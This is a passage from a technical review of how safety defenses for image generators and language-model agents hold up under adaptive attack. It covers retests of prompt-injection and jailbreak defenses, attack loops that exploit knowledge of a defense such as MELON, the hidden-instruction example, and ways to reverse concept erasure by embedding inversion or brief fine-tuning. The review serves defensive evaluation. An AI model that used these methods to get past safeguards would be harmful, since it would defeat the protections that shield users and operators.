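Suppose a step along (1, 2) makes a picture more like a watercolor and a step along (1, −1) raises the recognizer's safety score. The dot product is −1, so a step toward the watercolor lowers the safety score somewhat. The formula gives (1.5, 1.5). A small step in that direction still makes the picture more like a watercolor but leaves the safety score unchanged. If the two directions were exactly opposite, the result would be zero, and getting zero throughout a search would be real evidence of a conflict.

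Bryniarski and colleagues used these methods on four previously unbroken detectors. Against one of them, they raised the attack success rate from the reported 2% to 100% with the same limit on changes to the image. Their attacks reduced all four classifiers to 0% accuracy, and the detectors did worse than random guessing. Pixels are easier to adjust gradually than words, so these results don't predict what would happen to SafeGuider, but they do show that a failed weighted-sum attack is poor evidence that two goals conflict.

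Researchers could test the argument on image generators by running this kind of search on embeddings from many starting points and judging content from the finished picture. If the search failed even when free to choose any embedding, the conflict would be convincing. If it succeeded on embeddings but not on typed prompts, the protection would come from the difficulty of finding suitable words.

### SafeGuider in its competitors' tests

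*SafeGuider* reports that 0.01% of Ring-A-Bell's nudity prompts succeeded, while Huang and colleagues measured 22%. The figures differ mostly because the two teams counted different things.

Suppose 100 people ask for a watercolor and the recognizer catches 98 of the prompts. SafeGuider rewrites those 98, but 18 of them still produce watercolors, as do the two that the recognizer missed. SafeGuider's definition counts only those two, so the success rate is 2%, while Huang and colleagues count all 20. The adaptive test also leaves out prompts that are caught but still work after rewriting, so its 1.84% doesn't cover attackers who succeed that way.

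*SafeGuider* reports image results separately, as the share of nudity removed relative to the undefended model. The next table compares this with the reduction in flagged images implied by Huang and colleagues' results.

| Prompts | Passed the recognizer, own test | Nudity removed, own test | Flagged without a defense, Huang and colleagues | Flagged with SafeGuider, Huang and colleagues | Implied reduction |
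|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 5.48% | 83.33% | 45% | 7% | 84% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.01% | 81.71% | 94% | 22% | 77% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 1.12% | 93.32% | 73% | 9% | 88% |

Jing and colleagues also tested SafeGuider, on I2P's sexual prompts, and found that it reduced the share of unsafe pictures from 72.64% to 11.44%, again a reduction of 84%. The two teams' measures aren't identical, but their results for pictures are quite close, which seems to support SafeGuider's reported removal rates.

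The choice of measure also affects how SafeGuider compares with other defenses. In its main comparison, *SafeGuider* scores filters by how many prompts get past them and methods such as SLD by how many prompts lead to unsafe pictures. It scores SafeGuider as a filter, although SafeGuider produces a picture for every prompt, as SLD does. On Ring-A-Bell, 0.01% of prompts get past SafeGuider, while 81.21% lead to unsafe pictures with SLD-Max. When both are measured by how much nudity they remove, SafeGuider still does better, but by much less (81.71% against 40.93%).

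Detector settings also differ between papers. Huang and colleagues count nine kinds of exposed body part, while *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) counts only the five most explicit. In Huang and colleagues' Ring-A-Bell pictures from the undefended model, 167 of the 348 detections were of parts missing from the shorter list. Many pictures contain several detections, so using the shorter list wouldn't halve the success rate. Huang and colleagues give this breakdown for most defenses but not for SafeGuider, so the 22% can't be recalculated for the shorter list.

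Both outside teams were promoting their own defenses and had an interest in SafeGuider doing badly. Huang and colleagues tuned AEGIS by comparing many combinations of settings but ran its competitors at default settings. Still, their figures don't look slanted, because they are close to the removal rates SafeGuider reported, and three older methods beat AEGIS on Ring-A-Bell. The MMA-Diffusion result may even overstate SafeGuider's performance, because SafeGuider's training data included prompts from that collection.

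The comparison is least even on prompts describing look-alikes, where the rate was 37% for SafeGuider and 3% for AEGIS. Huang and colleagues had used such prompts to select AEGIS's heads, but SafeGuider's recognizer had not been trained on them. They didn't retrain SafeGuider with these prompts, but when they retrained ESD, a weight-editing method, with them, its rate fell from 80% to zero and picture quality declined somewhat.

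## Twelve language-model defenses retested with large attack budgets

The teams that built SafeGuider and AEGIS ran their own adaptive tests, each with a few methods at most. Outside attackers have tested language-model safeguards with far more computing power, and with prize money for people who beat them. Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

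The twelve defenses address two problems, jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model produce something its developers have forbidden. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. Someone else hides instructions in text that an AI agent (a language model that can use tools such as email) reads, and the agent carries them out.

### Four kinds of defense

Three of the defenses add text to the prompt. Spotlighting inserts markers that separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. RPO uses an optimizer to find wording that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

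Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign instead retrain the model on examples of attacks. They change the weights, so they are not inference-time defenses. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate classifiers that check for signs of an attack, much like the prompt filters for image generators.

The last two depend on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with one to summarize what the tools returned. Suppose a user asks an agent to count the otter photos in a shared folder, and a file in the folder tells the agent to email the photos to a stranger. If the agent tries to send the email in both runs, the instruction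 must have come from the folder.

### Propose, score, select, update

All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each one comes to beating the defended system, selects the most promising, and uses them to update the next round of proposals. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

- The gradient attack uses the model's gradients to choose which words to change.
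- In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model gets five tries in a row and sees the defended system's response and a score after each one. Training on many such sessions then makes successful approaches more likely. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing the defense.
- The search attack keeps a pool of candidates, which one language model rewrites and another rates from 1 to 10. It can query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.
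- The human attack was an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

The researchers chose the methods they thought most likely to work on each defense, so the results don't rank the defenses against each other.

Scoring is often the hardest part of the attack loop. If the only feedback is success or failure and every early attempt fails, the loop has nothing to improve on. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a defense for agents, reports that an adaptive attack on that defense scored zero for most configurations, and it does not present the failed runs as evidence of robustness. A more detailed score can also mislead. The attacker working on StruQ learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defense, so Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand.

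### What the retests found

Nasr and colleagues tested eight of the defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles work such as messages and travel bookings. They compared AgentDojo's fixed attack template with their search attack on 80 scenarios. The table shows attack success rates for seven of these defenses, and its last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

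| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, search | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
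| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, but search succeeded 75% of the time. A developer who tested a new safeguard on GPT-5 Mini with the fixed attack would therefore get a perfect score even if the safeguard did nothing.

Nasr and colleagues report that attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1% with a fixed attack and above 95% with search, but both figures depend on the underlying model. The 1% comes from using Spotlighting with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist prompt injection, where the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time without Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate only from 30% to 28%. Search succeeded less than 95% of the time on GPT-5 Mini. The researchers think a larger budget would break that model too,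 but they didn't test this.

In MetaSecAlign's original evaluation, attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but search attacks succeeded 96% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, and the model then performed the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense. PIGuard resisted attacks better than the other classifiers, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without it.

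The MELON results are a rare measurement of how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. On Llama 3.3 70B, search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it soon found instructions that took effect in only one of the two runs MELON compares, and the success rate rose to 95%.

A smaller retest, in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, found a smaller gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. It tested defenses including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small model, Qwen3-4B. The highest attack success rate against each defense averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. The gap may be smaller because the attacks were weaker.

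Nasr and colleagues also left out a family of defenses that includes CaMeL. With these defenses, an agent plans its actions before reading any untrusted text, so the attacks could not have worked in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit only a limited set of tasks, but because the study didn't test them, it doesn't show that every approach fails.

### Why gradients work less well on words

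Gradient attacks defeated most of the image-classifier defenses described earlier, but they are less reliable on language models because text is made of discrete tokens. An attacker can raise a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51 but can't change a word by a similarly small amount. The model turns each token into a vector, and the gradient shows which way to move that vector. The moved vector usually doesn't match any token, so the attacker has to replace it with the vector of a real one.

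Suppose embeddings have only one number, with "otter" at 0, "beaver" at 1 and "walrus" at 3, and the gradient at "otter" points upward. A small step to 0.3 is still closest to "otter", so the text doesn't change. A larger step to 2.4 is closest to "walrus", but the gradient measured at 0 may be useless that far away. Small changes in wording can also change a model's behavior unpredictably.

The best-known gradient method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, therefore has to test many candidates. It uses 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to optimize about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used this method only against RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, so it can still work well. They still recommend attacks that work directly on text for most purposes.

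### People and automated attackers

The contest and the search attack shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search, and the search's results varied a lot between runs. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

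People can still find approaches that a program misses, because they can invent a pretext that fits the task and change it when the agent treats it as suspicious. The search tried many disguises and formats, but the researchers noticed no completely new strategy.

Automated attackers have since improved. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an OpenAI model to write prompt injections by having it compete against defending models that were learning at the same time. On scenarios from a late-2025 contest, the model succeeded far more often than the human participants. The researchers caution that people may still think of kinds of attack that the model would not.

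OpenAI then used the attacker to train GPT-5.6, after which the attacker succeeded against that model less than 4% of the time. The same kind of adversarial training, in which attacks improve as the defender does, remained effective for image classifiers. However, GPT-5.6 was tested against the same attacker that supplied its training examples, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

### Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini

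*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested its own models. In the test scenarios, an agent reads an email or calendar entry containing hidden instructions to send the attacker private information, such as a passport number. The attacker doesn't know this information or the rest of the conversation, so the same text has to work on 500 conversations that weren't used to create it.

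The researchers tested eight defenses on Gemini 2.0. For the non-adaptive test, they optimized the attacks against the undefended model and then replayed them on each defense. For the adaptive test, they optimized the attacks with each defense running. The table gives the highest success rate among three attack methods.

| Defense | What it does | Non-adaptive | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context examples | Describes prompt injection before the agent reads the text | 67.6% | 98.4% |
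| Spotlighting | Marks the untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing | Has another model reword the untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning | Tells the agent afterward not to reveal private information | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks statistically unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Self-reflection | Asks the same model whether an attack took place | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Retrieved-data classifier | Compares the response with the untrusted text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
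| User-instruction classifier | Compares the response with the user's request only | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attacks did worse than the older ones in two rows, but an informed attacker can always reuse the older attacks, so the higher figure is the better estimate. Shi and colleagues suspect that these defenses gave the optimizer a poor signal without being robust, much as obfuscated gradients do.

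The warning's position seems to matter a great deal. Instructions placed before the untrusted text barely helped, while a warning placed after it reduced the highest adaptive rate to 10.8%. But that warning could also stop an agent from giving a passport number to a travel agency at the user's request. The user-instruction classifier did best, perhaps because it never receives the untrusted text, so the attacker can't address it directly. The researchers warn that both defenses probably benefited from a simple test in which the attacker needed only one extra action.

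They also trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks paired with safe responses. When they replayed 1,799 older attack prompts, the success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. But new attacks optimized against Gemini 2.5 succeeded up to 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Adding the warning to the trained model reduced the 94.6% to 6.2%.

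### How large a budget is realistic?

One objection to these tests is that real attackers rarely get hundreds of tries. A company can limit requests and watch for repeated failures, and a stranger who emails someone else's AI agent may never see its response. By contrast, the search attack on the classifier defenses received each classifier's confidence score.

Nasr and colleagues reply that a defense isn't secure if ordinary hardware can break it in a day. Their attacks also needed less than the allowed budget. When search succeeded, it took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the defense and the model. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful attack against undefended Gemini 2.0. Human experts cost more, and for *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven of them spent 144 hours and about $20,000 to produce 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked against at least one model.

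Limits on retries can still reduce the risk considerably. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 paid attackers beat GPT-5 Mini on 36.2% of tasks, but only 1.5% of their individual attempts succeeded. Robustness training reduced these rates to 11.7% and 0.4%, and adding an output monitor reduced them further, to 7.1% and 0.2%. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), Dziemian, Lin and colleagues found success rates of 0.5% to 8.5% per attempt across 13 models in a public contest. They describe their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed, because participants could see the conversation and knew which action to trigger.

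The per-attempt figure matters most when failures are visible and set the attacker back. But an attacker can often practice in private, for instance on their own account with the same product, and send the victim only the version that works. In the Gemini tests, attacks still worked on conversations the attacker had never seen, which shows that this is feasible. Someone with an open-weight model can practice as much as they like.

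The skill of the attacking model matters too. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had 16 cooperating agents attack Gemini 4 Argon. Within 150 queries, almost no attacks succeeded when weaker Gemini models ran the agents, but 13% succeeded when Gemini 4 Argon ran them, rising to 34% within 320 queries. The attackers' goals were harmless, and the researchers had switched off Google's external safeguards, so these figures don't measure the finished product's security. They do suggest that an unchanged defense can become weaker as better attacking models come out.

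### Are image generators more like classifiers or language models?

None of these studies attacked an image generator. Image generators and language models both turn the prompt into continuous vectors, so that step alone doesn't show that image generators are more like classifiers. Whether the attacker can submit a vector directly matters more.

Someone with an open-weight image model can give it an embedding vector directly and adjust that vector as gradually as the pixels of a photo. Pham and colleagues did this when they defeated negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). On a website that accepts only typed prompts, the attacker has to turn the vector back into words and faces the same difficulty as with a language model. A failed gradient search on typed prompts is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than a failed search on embeddings.

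Attack attempts are easier to score on image generators than on agents, because a picture can look slightly more like an otter than the last one did, whereas an agent either sends the email or doesn't. But a text encoder such as CLIP doesn't follow instructions, so the pretexts that fool agents have no obvious equivalent. The closest is probably a description that avoids the forbidden word.

The defenses that work may also differ between text and image models. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine setups meant to stop a model from revealing secrets. The only one that prevented every leak, across 15,000 attacks, used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it. A program can search a response for a known password, but it has no exact pattern to look for in a picture of an otter, so an image filter has to rely on a classifier,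 which an attacker can also try to fool.

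## Concept erasure in the weights compared with defenses at inference time

Someone who runs an open-weight image model on their own computer can leave out the safety checker, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD). Concept erasure changes the weights instead, so the downloaded model already contains the defense. The most robust erasure methods withstand prompt and embedding searches that defeat simpler methods, but they make the model worse at drawing other things. They also protect only against attackers who don't change the weights. A few minutes of further training can bring back an object erased with either of two well-known methods.

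### Why developers moved the defense into the weights

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues wanted a defense that users could not disable. One alternative was to remove unwanted pictures from the training data and train a new model, as Stable Diffusion's developers did for version 2.0. This took 150,000 hours of GPU time. Using the I2P prompts, Gandikota and colleagues still found exposed body parts in 417 images from version 2.0, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

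Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) edits a finished model in 1,000 short training steps. It needs the name of the concept but no pictures. The ESD paper claimed that the erasure "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights", but later tests contradicted this.

### ESD trains the model to steer away

ESD aims to make a picture $x$ less likely the more strongly the original model associates it with the unwanted concept $c$:

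$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ is the original weights, $\theta$ is the edited weights, and $\eta$ sets the strength. Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)\,P(c)/P(x)$. Taking the gradient of the logarithm then gives

$$\nabla \log P_\theta(x) = \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x) - \eta\,\big[\nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P_{\theta^*}(x)\big].$$

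$P(c)$ drops out because it doesn't depend on the picture. A diffusion model's noise prediction is a rescaled version of this kind of gradient, so the formula becomes a target for the edited model's prediction:

$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t, c) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) - \eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, c) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)\big]$$

During training, the edited model generates partly denoised images of the concept. A frozen copy of the original model makes the two predictions on the right, and training adjusts the edited model to match the result.

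In the earlier otter example, the network predicted 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.28 with "otter". With $\eta = 1$, ESD trains it to predict 0.12 for "otter". At a guidance scale of 7.5, the guided value for this prompt is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.08 = 0.80 in the original model and 0.20 − 7.5 × 0.08 = −0.40 in the edited model, assuming the edit hasn't changed the empty-prompt prediction. The edit pushes the output away from otters much as a negative prompt would, but the user can't omit it.

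ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters, and suits art styles that people request by name. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits content such as nudity, which can appear without anyone asking for it. Erasing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also made pictures in other artists' styles resemble his somewhat less. ESD-x had little effect on other artists' styles, but it acts mainly when the prompt contains Van Gogh's name.

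### UCE edits the weights in one calculation

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, replaced training with a direct calculation. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) changes only the matrices $W$ that turn text embeddings into keys and values in the cross-attention layers. The developer lists the concepts to erase, $E$, chooses a replacement embedding $c_i^*$ for each, and lists other concepts to preserve, $P$. UCE then finds the matrix that minimizes

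$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \|W c_i - W^{\text{old}} c_i^*\|_2^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \|W c_j - W^{\text{old}} c_j\|_2^2 .$$

The first sum makes each erased concept act like its replacement, and the second keeps the preserved concepts as they were. The solution is

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} W^{\text{old}} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}.$$

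Suppose that embeddings have two numbers and $W^{\text{old}}$ is the single row (4, 1). The embedding of "otter" is (1, 0), so its value is 4. A developer wants to give "otter" the old value of "animal", whose embedding is (0.5, 0.5) and whose value is therefore 2.5. The developer also wants to keep "river", whose embedding is (0, 1), at 1. The solution is $W$ = (2.5, 1).

Calculating the weight edit takes less than a minute and adds nothing to image generation time. Gandikota and colleagues erased up to 100 artists at once with little loss of quality. FID (lower is better) was 14.49 for the original model, 15.09 after 100 erasures and 72.40 after 500.

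Although UCE changes the weights, its effect is the same as changing the text embedding. $W^{\text{old}}$ appears at the left of every term in the first bracket, so it factors out:

$$W = W^{\text{old}} M, \qquad M = \Big(\sum_{E} c_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

$M$ contains only text embeddings, so it is the same for every layer. Running the edited model on a prompt is therefore the same as multiplying each of the prompt's 77 vectors by $M$ and then running the original model. If $M$ has an inverse, a single embedding can cancel the edit in all the layers at once. In the example, that embedding is (2, −1), which gives 2.5 × 2 − 1 = 4, the original value for "otter".

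Textual inversion adjusts only a word's vector before the text encoder, so it may not reach that exact embedding. Still, the calculation helps explain why ordinary inversion was enough against weight edits in the 2023 study by Pham and colleagues, while negative prompts and SLD required a search that included the guidance. Ordinary words can also get past this kind of edit. According to *Concept Unlearning via Cross-Attention Activation Projection for Diffusion Models*, existing closed-form methods represent a concept by a few short prompts that name it, and they consistently fail to stop paraphrases that evoke the concept without naming it.

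### Steering away from a concept or destroying it

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways an edited model might stop drawing otters. In "guidance-based avoidance", the edit redirects the model's response to the prompt but leaves its ability to draw otters intact. In "destruction-based removal", the edit makes otters unlikely whatever the input, so a request for one produces something similar that the model can still draw, perhaps a beaver.

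To tell the two apart, they edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles, and examined the results with four kinds of probe:

- **Searching for an input.** Textual inversion looks for a word vector that produces the concept, and UnlearnDiffAtk looks for a prompt.
- **Giving visual context.** The edited model fills in a hidden part of a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture that the original model started.
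- **Adding noise.** Extra random noise at each denoising step lets the picture wander further from its usual path.
- **Tracing the replacement.** The researchers make the erasure gradually stronger and watch what the model draws instead.

The tests also covered four methods besides ESD and UCE. Gradient ascent trains the model to make pictures of the concept less likely. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that still produce the concept and removes their effect. *STEREO* (Srivatsan, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) uses textual inversion to attack the model during erasure.

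The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased concept, in percent. The last column gives the rate for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

| Method | Named in the prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Finishing an early picture | Finishing a later picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
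| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

When the prompt names the concept, the methods in all seven rows appear to work. Textual inversion raises recognition of the concept from 4.4% to 71.2% for UCE, but only from 0.0% to 6.3% for STEREO. STEREO's greater robustness comes with lower accuracy on unrelated concepts, at 52.8% compared with 75.0% for UCE.

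Some of STEREO's resistance could come from the model drawing everything less recognizably. But if the rate under textual inversion had fallen only in proportion to accuracy on unrelated concepts, it would have been about 50%, not 6.3%. The trade-off between resistance and accuracy also isn't fixed, since the task-vector method did as well as STEREO against textual inversion and kept 60.4% accuracy on unrelated concepts.

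### Where the two categories break down

STEREO did much worse when it was given a partly finished picture to complete. The erased concept was recognizable in 3.2% of the completed pictures when the original model had done only the first few steps, and in 21.2% when it had done more. Gradient ascent, which was about as bad as STEREO at unrelated concepts, completed only 3.2% of the later pictures recognizably, so the increase is probably not just because any model could finish a half-drawn otter. STEREO therefore seems to leave more of the concept in the model than its results under textual inversion suggest.

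In the other picture-based probe, the models filled in a hidden area of a picture. The classifier recognized the concept 62% to 69% of the time for the edited models, compared with 78% for the original model. These results are harder to interpret because the classifier judged the whole picture, including the part that the researchers had supplied. STEREO had the lowest similarity score for the hidden area alone. The task-vector method reproduced recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, despite its good results against textual inversion.

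The noise probe's results need careful interpretation because the researchers ran it several times and kept the picture most similar to the concept. Even so, an ordinary sampler that adds some randomness at each step raised recognition to 13% for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x, from close to zero with the usual sampler, which adds no randomness after the start. A user could therefore weaken these erasures just by choosing a different sampler.

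In the last probe, gradient ascent and the task-vector method tended to produce one consistent replacement for the concept, while ESD's replacements varied. Lu and colleagues take this as support for their distinction but acknowledge that a method that only steers can also produce a consistent replacement. UCE is designed to do this. They call the distinction "not absolute" and cite STEREO and the task-vector method as exceptions.

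### Light fine-tuning brings erased objects back

None of these probes changes the edited weights. Liu and Zhang (2025) did change them in *Erased or Dormant?*, using two kinds of light fine-tuning on models from which ESD or UCE had erased ten objects, including a church, a golf ball and a French horn. The first reverses ESD's objective to push the model toward the erased concept. The second is DreamBooth, a personalization method that trains on a few example pictures. The table gives the average percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the object.

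| Erasure method | Original model | After erasure | After reversed training | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.88 | 0.48 | 76.68 | 46.98 |
| UCE | 74.88 | 11.24 | 48.80 | 58.25 |

Reversed training undid ESD completely. In a timing test on the concept "cassette player", both kinds of fine-tuning took less than seven minutes on one GPU.

Liu and Zhang conclude that erasure leaves the model's ability to draw the concept largely intact. Their results are stronger evidence that the defense is easy to undo than that the ability survives. DreamBooth's example pictures may teach the model the object again, and Liu and Zhang did not compare it with a model that had never learned the object.

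The target in the reversed training adds the difference between the predictions for the concept and for an empty prompt, but it is unclear which model supplies these predictions. The text suggests the erased model, while the formula uses the symbol for the model before erasure. In the otter example, the difference is −0.08 after ESD, so adding it would push the picture even further from otters. The method makes more sense if the original model supplied the predictions, but then the training may have copied the concept back from the original instead of reviving something left in the erased model.

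Researchers have tried to make weights resist this kind of training, mostly for language models. In *One Step to the Side*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defenses against malicious fine-tuning and attacked six of them. They tested five on Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the sixth on a single released model. All six failed against an attacker who took the defense into account. They suspect that any defense that blocks access to an ability without removing it will fail. They tested no image models, so the results are only suggestive for ESD or STEREO.

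### Adversarial erasure and the attacker it addresses

Adversarial erasure is the strongest defense so far against attackers who search for an input without changing the weights. It is based on adversarial training, the defense that held up best for image classifiers. *R.A.C.E* (2024) was an early version built on ESD.

STEREO's first stage erases the concept, uses textual inversion to find an embedding that brings it back, erases that too, and repeats. This badly damages the model. In a test on nudity, FID rose from 14.13 to 50.32, and textual inversion still succeeded 55% of the time. In the second stage, Srivatsan and colleagues therefore keep only the embeddings that the attacks found, return to the original weights, and erase everything at once.

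The second stage balances those embeddings against ordinary prompts, called anchors, that place the concept in a harmless setting. Write $\Delta(p) = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, p) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing)$ for the pull of a prompt $p$. Leaving out a step that rescales part of each pull, the target for training is

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t, \varnothing) + (\eta - 1)\Big[\Delta(p_a) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta(p_i^*)\Big],$$

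where $p_a$ is an anchor and $p_1^*, \dots, p_K^*$ are the embeddings to erase. Suppose the empty-prompt prediction is 0.20, the anchor "an otter by a river" gives 0.31, and two adversarial embeddings give 0.28 and 0.26. With $\eta = 2$, the target is 0.20 + 0.11 − 0.07 = 0.24. The subtraction removes most of the otter's pull and leaves some of the river's.

In the nudity test, textual inversion succeeded against the finished model only 4% of the time, and FID was between 15 and 16. When the model was trained with the same objective but without learned embeddings, the attack succeeded 46% of the time.

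Earlier adversarial methods had mostly defended against attacks that search for prompts. In *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods with three such attacks. The table compares the highest success rate from those attacks with the rates that Srivatsan and colleagues measured for embedding inversion. All rates are in percent. The two teams used different classifiers for Van Gogh's style.

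| Method | Tench (a fish), prompt attacks | Tench, embedding inversion | Van Gogh, prompt attacks | Van Gogh, embedding inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 100 | 97.2 | 100 | 68.0 |
| RECE | 10 | 93.6 | 64 | 55.2 |
| R.A.C.E. | 20 | 92.6 | 4 | 95.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8 | 91.0 | 4 | 51.8 |
| STEREO | not tested | 9.8 | 0 | 17.0 |

Embedding inversion recovered the erased concept, tench, in 91% of images from a model trained with AdvUnlearn, a weakness that testing only prompts would miss. *SuMa* (2025) likewise found that AdvUnlearn and R.A.C.E. remain vulnerable to inversion, and that STEREO resists it but reduces image quality.

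Srivatsan and colleagues describe STEREO's loss of image quality as small, because FID rose by only about two points. However, FID may not reflect a drop in how recognizable particular objects are, which Lu and colleagues measured. STEREO also takes longer than closed-form edits, and Srivatsan and colleagues say it may have trouble erasing several concepts at once.

STEREO's low rates under embedding inversion also need a caveat, because it was trained against this kind of attack. Lu and colleagues independently measured a rate of 6.3%, which supports the original result, but they also used existing attacks rather than designing one for STEREO. Its rate rose to 21.2% on the partly finished pictures, a kind of input it had not been trained on.

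Yin and colleagues' own method, S-GRACE, kept the success rate of all three prompt attacks at or below 4% for every object and art style they tested, though they acknowledge that embedding inversion still defeats it. They also show that an attack success rate of zero can be misleading. Removing either of two terms from their training objective achieved this, but FID rose to about 90 because the model could no longer produce coherent pictures.

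S-GRACE edits only the text encoder. Yin and colleagues consider this an advantage because people can move the edited encoder into other models that use the same encoder. But a home user can just as easily restore the original, so this particular weight edit is almost as easy to leave out as SLD.

Adversarial erasure addresses an attacker who chooses the prompt or the embedding but does not touch the weights, such as a visitor to a website that accepts uploaded embeddings. STEREO should protect such a site much better than ESD or UCE. The site's operator could also run SLD and a safety checker, since visitors can't remove those either. An attacker who has the weights can try fine-tuning instead. Liu and Zhang tested that only on ESD and UCE, so it is unclear whether STEREO would resist fine-tuning any longer.

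## What a threat model for open image models must state

A threat model must state in advance who is attacking, because whether STEREO is a good defense depends on the attacker. For an open-weight image model, the people to consider range from a user who gets an unwanted picture by accident to someone who retrains the model and gives away the result.

### The cases side by side

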